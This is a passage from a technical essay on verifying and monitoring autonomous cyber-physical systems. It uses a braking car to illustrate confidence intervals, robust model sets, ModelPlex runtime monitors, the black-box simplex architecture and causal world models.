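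Clarke and colleagues tried the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (memory elements) and 10,000 lines of code. Two existing verification programs had failed on it, but theirs found a subtle error after simplifying 144 variables and refining the model three times. Finding the refinement that keeps the model as small as possible is NP-hard, so they use a faster method that gives a reasonable one.

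Step 3 requires something more exact than the model to compare the path with. For a chip, this is the design itself, while for the car it is the claim that the road allows braking of at least 4 m/s², so the refined model is sound only if that claim is true. Suppose the interval is instead 3 to 8 m/s², and the counterexample is a car that brakes at 3 m/s² and hits the obstacle. If the route has packed snow, the path is real and the plan has to change. If the car only drives in a dry underground car park, an argument from physics may exclude the path. If the only reason to doubt the path is that no test has produced such a stop, the team has to keep it in the model, but now knows which test to run next.

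A team can also leave the model unchanged and improve the controller. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis suggests adding the verifier's counterexamples to the controller's training data.

### Intervals that shrink as data arrive

An interval model of a detector narrows as the team records more frames. If the detector misses the obstacle in *n* of *M* independent frames, and the team accepts a probability α that the interval is wrong, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from

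Beta⁻¹(α/2; *n*, *M* − *n* + 1) to Beta⁻¹(1 − α/2; *n* + 1, *M* − *n*),

where Beta⁻¹(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has probability *q*. The upper end is the miss rate at which *n* misses or fewer would have a probability of only α/2. The lower end is the rate at which *n* or more would. For α = 5 per cent:

- 5 misses in 100 frames give an interval from 1.6 to 11.3 per cent.
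- 50 misses in 1,000 frames give an interval from 3.7 to 6.5 per cent.

Suppose that missing two particular frames in a row causes a collision, and that the specification allows a collision probability of at most 1 per cent. The worst-case probability is 0.113², or 1.3 per cent, with the first interval and 0.43 per cent with the second. With the same detector, the plan therefore fails the specification when the interval is based on 100 frames and passes when it is based on 1,000.

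The proof needs every interval to be right at once, so Peper and colleagues divide α by the number of error sizes that their model distinguishes in each state, which is 11 for the small car in the valley. But that model also has a grid of 37 × 29 = 1,073 states, and their algorithm doesn't divide α by the number of states. With α at 5 per cent, up to 54 states on average could have a wrong interval. Dividing α by both numbers would fix this mistake and make the intervals only about 60 per cent wider if there are plenty of data in each state.

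Recalculating the interval as data arrive creates a similar problem, because each new 95 per cent interval is another chance to miss the true rate. The team can allow the first interval an error probability of 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25 per cent, and keep halving it, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, all the intervals then contain the true rate. Their overlap never widens as more are added. If they stop overlapping, the rate has probably changed, and the team should go back to a wider interval.

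However many frames there are, they support the interval only for the conditions in which the team recorded them.

### Keeping what the data could not yet tell apart

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent study decision-makers who suspect that their preferred model, the reference model, is wrong. These decision-makers plan for the worst case among alternative models near the reference. To decide which alternatives are near enough to include, Hansen and Sargent consider how hard it would be to tell each one from the reference.

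Suppose someone sees *n* observations, knows they come from either the reference model or an alternative, and picks the model that makes them more probable. The detection-error probability is the chance of picking wrongly if the reference is true, averaged with the chance of picking wrongly if the alternative is true. It is 50 per cent if the observations can't distinguish the models, and close to zero if they nearly always can. The decision-maker keeps every alternative with a detection-error probability above a threshold, say 10 per cent.

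Suppose the reference model treats a car's deceleration as normally distributed, with an average of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation σ of 1 m/s². After *n* stops, the detection-error probability for an alternative whose average differs by δ is Φ(−δ√*n*/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an alternative average of 5.5 m/s², this probability is 10.6 per cent after 25 stops, so the alternative stays in the set. After 100 stops it is 0.6 per cent, and the alternative drops out. The set of averages narrows from about 5.5–6.5 m/s² to about 5.7–6.3 m/s². If the reference average is estimated from the same stops, these ranges are almost exactly the usual 99 per cent confidence intervals.

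How much protection this gives depends on which alternatives the team considers. Suppose one alternative agrees with the reference except that the brakes fail completely on a small fraction *p* of stops. The two can be told apart only if a failure happens, so the detection-error probability after *n* stops is half of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 100 stops, the method keeps every *p* up to 1.6 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 16,000 stops. A team that varied only the average would not consider these alternatives, so its envelope would look much narrower.

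The calculation is also based on what data *would* show, so its result depends on which conditions the data come from. If all the stops were in summer, a model in which the road is always icy has a detection-error probability near zero, and the method discards it. A model in which the road is icy only in winter makes the same predictions for summer as the reference does, so its detection-error probability is 50 per cent and the method keeps it. To exclude it, the team has to test in winter.

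### A monitor derived from the proof

All three methods narrow the envelope before the system runs. A team can also check that the system stays inside the envelope while it runs. ModelPlex, developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives these checks from the verified model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the checks come with a proof of correctness.

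ModelPlex begins with a theorem of the form *A* → [α\*]*S*, where α is one round of the model, in which the controller makes a decision and the physical system then evolves. This means that if condition *A* holds at the start, the safety condition *S* holds after any number of rounds. ModelPlex turns the model of one round into a formula that compares the values before and after the round. The formula is true only if the model allows some round that leads from the old values to the new ones. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that can't measure everything.

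For the braking car, let the speed be *v* before a round of *t* seconds and *v*⁺ after it. The monitor checks that *v* − *v*⁺ lies between 4*t* and 8*t*, and that the distance covered is (*v* + *v*⁺)*t*/2 if the deceleration is steady within the round. A car that starts at 20 m/s should be moving at 16 to 18 m/s after half a second. As long as every round passes, the drive so far is a run of the model, and the theorem covers it. The monitor checks, for one drive, the step condition that a proof otherwise assumes for all drives.

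ModelPlex also produces a monitor for the controller's decisions, so the controller itself needs no proof. If the controller proposes to wait a second before braking, the monitor rejects the command before it takes effect, and a fallback controller brakes instead. The other monitor can detect an unexpectedly slippery road only after the car has driven on it.

Measurement error adds to the delay. Suppose each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s and the real deceleration is 2 m/s². The monitor can't raise an alarm until the readings rule out a deceleration of 4 m/s², which may take one second. The car covers 19 m in that time.

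A probability takes longer still to check. A single miss can't refute a claim that the miss rate is at most 10 per cent, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence, for example with the betting test. Suppose the miss rate jumps to 50 per cent and the gambler bets on that rate. He has 20 times his stake after about 6 frames, but a monitor that raises an alarm at that point could do so falsely on up to one drive in 20. Raising the threshold to 10,000 times his stake limits false alarms to one drive in 10,000, but he then needs about 18 frames, or 1.8 seconds at ten frames a second. If the miss rate rises only to 20 per cent, he needs about 207 frames to reach the higher threshold even if he bets on the right rate, and a car at 20 m/s travels over 400 m in that time.

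### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

The simplex architecture is an older way to combine a powerful but unverifiable controller with a simple, verified one. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller if the powerful one could cause harm in the near future. Engineers have to prove in advance that the simple controller is safe, which is hard if the system's dynamics are complicated.

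*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery.) At each step, the main controller proposes a command and the backup controller extends it into a plan that ends in a safe state. The decision module uses a model to check the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the stored plan.

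The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan even if both controllers are wrong. A module that rejected every proposal would also meet this guarantee, so Mehmood and colleagues add a theorem on transparency. Under this theorem, the main controller stays in charge throughout if each of its commands leaves a safe way out, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

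Suppose the obstacle is 70 m ahead of the braking car and the main controller commands a steady 20 m/s. The plan "continue for half a second, then brake" needs at most 10 + 50 = 60 m, so the module accepts it. It accepts the same plan again with 60 m left but rejects it with 50 m left, and the car then brakes according to the stored plan. The car stops right at the obstacle if the road allows exactly 4 m/s² of braking, but hits it at about 3 m/s if the road allows only 3.9 m/s².

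This system lets the car reach the limit of what the model allows before it intervenes, and the same happened in Mehmood and colleagues' simulations. In one, F-16s flew towards each other across a circle, with neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft as the backup. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, while black-box simplex, set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet. The limit was three times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision, so the aircraft had room for some error in the model, whereas a car with a predicted stopping distance of 50 m has no such room when the obstacle is 50 m away.

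In a stress test with 12 simulated robots, the module rejected the main controller's proposal 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where 1.7 counted as a collision. The 10 rejections come from a single run, so they don't show how often such a module would intervene in normal use. The simulations also don't test whether the system can cope with a wrong model, since the robots and aircraft moved according to the same equations the module used for its checks. Mehmood and colleagues say the method needs an accurate model, but they don't consider this overly burdensome because conventional control theory needs one too.

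Checking a plan takes more computing if the model allows for uncertainty. In another simulation, Mehmood and colleagues let each robot's position and velocity drift slightly at every step. The decision module then had to check all the positions each robot might reach, a set that grows as the plan looks further ahead. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots on a laptop. The aircraft are harder to check in time. The laptop simulates one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, so a single processor simulating all 15 could look ahead only about 7 seconds in the 2 seconds between decisions. To check plans that need a longer look ahead, the module would need more processors. Otherwise, it would keep using the stored plan.

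### Monitoring in ARIA's plans

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis cites black-box simplex as an example of building a fast verifier into the system, which helps when checking every case in advance would take too much computing. He also wanted to monitor controllers that a verifier had fully certified beforehand. The monitor would watch the sensor readings and estimates on which the safety certificate depends, to detect when the real environment diverges from the model in a way that matters for safety. A car braking at 9 m/s² on fresh tyres would raise no alarm if the certificate relied only on the lower end of the braking interval.

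In the 2026 thesis, Ammann includes monitoring as an extra layer of defence. She hopes the tools people use to direct and audit AI systems will, among other things, check observations against the model and flag safety-relevant anomalies. That could be enough for an operator who has half an hour to revise a supply chain plan, but it may not be for the driver in the running example, who has two and a half seconds before the car reaches the obstacle.

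### A warning that comes too late

Suppose the road is so slippery that the car can brake at only 2 m/s², and the car detects this only when it starts to brake, at 20 m/s with 50 m left. Stopping would take 100 m, so the car reaches the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 2 × 50) ≈ 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. With perfect sensors, the monitor measures 19 m/s after half a second, when the model allows at most 18 m/s, and raises an alarm with 40 m left. The alarm doesn't prevent the collision, because the fallback is to brake and the car is already braking.

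Monitoring helps only if the system can detect a violation early enough to use its fallback, and if that fallback is also safe outside the envelope.

The lower end of the braking interval is hard to observe in normal driving. While the car cruises, every step passes the monitor's check without testing the brakes. Braking gently at 1.5 m/s² works equally well on this road and on a good one. To find out directly whether the road allows 4 m/s², the car has to brake that hard, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if someone is close behind.

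To stop in 50 m at 2 m/s², the car must be travelling at 14 m/s or less when the obstacle comes into view. Slowing from 20 to 14 m/s on this road takes another 50 m, so the car needs information about the surface at least 50 m before the obstacle comes into view. An indirect sign could come early enough, such as a thermometer reading near freezing or a warning from a car ahead, but the team needs evidence that the sign is reliable.

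Swerving might work as a fallback even on this road. If the tyres can also push the car sideways at 2 m/s², and the swerve starts one second after braking begins, the car moves about 3 m to the side before it reaches the obstacle. It needs roughly another 3 m to the side to straighten up, so it avoids the crash only if there are 6 m of clear road beside it, which nobody has proved in advance.

A team could instead design the fallback for 2 m/s². But if the alarm may not come until the car starts braking, the fallback works only if the car stays at or below 14 m/s on every road. The envelope of 4 to 8 m/s² would then have no benefit. With a reliable early warning, the car can drive at 20 m/s and slow to 14 m/s only where it has to. If that is a tenth of the route, each kilometre takes about 52 seconds on average instead of 71.

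The team also has to validate the warning. If one drive in 100 meets such a road and the monitor misses one such road in ten, the car drives too fast on a slippery road without warning on one drive in 1,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses at most one in ten, the team must test it on 29 slippery roads without a miss. Peper and colleagues' test for a changed environment flagged all ten changed environments and none of the four unchanged ones. With the same confidence, these results support a detection rate of at least 74 per cent and a false-alarm rate of at most 53 per cent. The test also used 1,000 trajectories from each environment, so engineers could use it to learn that a city differs from the one they modelled, but it could not warn a car about the next bend.

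### Models that keep track of their own assumptions

Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the need for monitoring should shape the world model itself. Zou writes that current world models predict well but usually leave out the assumptions, limits and causal relationships on which a safety claim depends. An autonomous vehicle validated for certain conditions has to check continuously whether those conditions still hold. If visibility gets worse, the vehicle has to notice the change and work out what it means for safe operation.

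The braking example contains such an assumption, because the car is safe at 20 m/s only if it can see obstacles 50 m ahead. If fog cuts visibility to 30 m, the highest provably safe speed falls to √(2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 15.5 m/s. A monitor that checks only the braking interval would raise no alarm, since the brakes work as well as before. If the model includes visibility as a variable, the car gets the early warning it lacked on the slippery road and can slow down before any obstacle appears.

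Zou also stresses the difference between correlation and cause. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case has to establish how lower visibility changes the risk of each action the car might take. Suppose human drivers slow down so much in fog that they have no more collisions than usual. A model trained on their records could rate fog as harmless. A car that relied on it and kept going at 20 m/s could hit an obstacle at up to 12.6 m/s.

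*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and four others, 2026) proposes formal, machine-verifiable models of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The models combine fixed constraints with probabilities and causal links. The paper applies them to driving examples to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements, and presents them as a basis for run-time monitoring. These examples can't show whether the approach would give earlier warnings on a real road.

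Such a model can track only the assumptions that somebody has written into it. A car that monitors visibility, temperature and the state of its brakes will slow down for fog and frost, but it will drive onto a patch of spilt diesel at full speed. The monitor on the braking interval will detect the diesel as soon as the car brakes, but by then the car may have only 50 m left.
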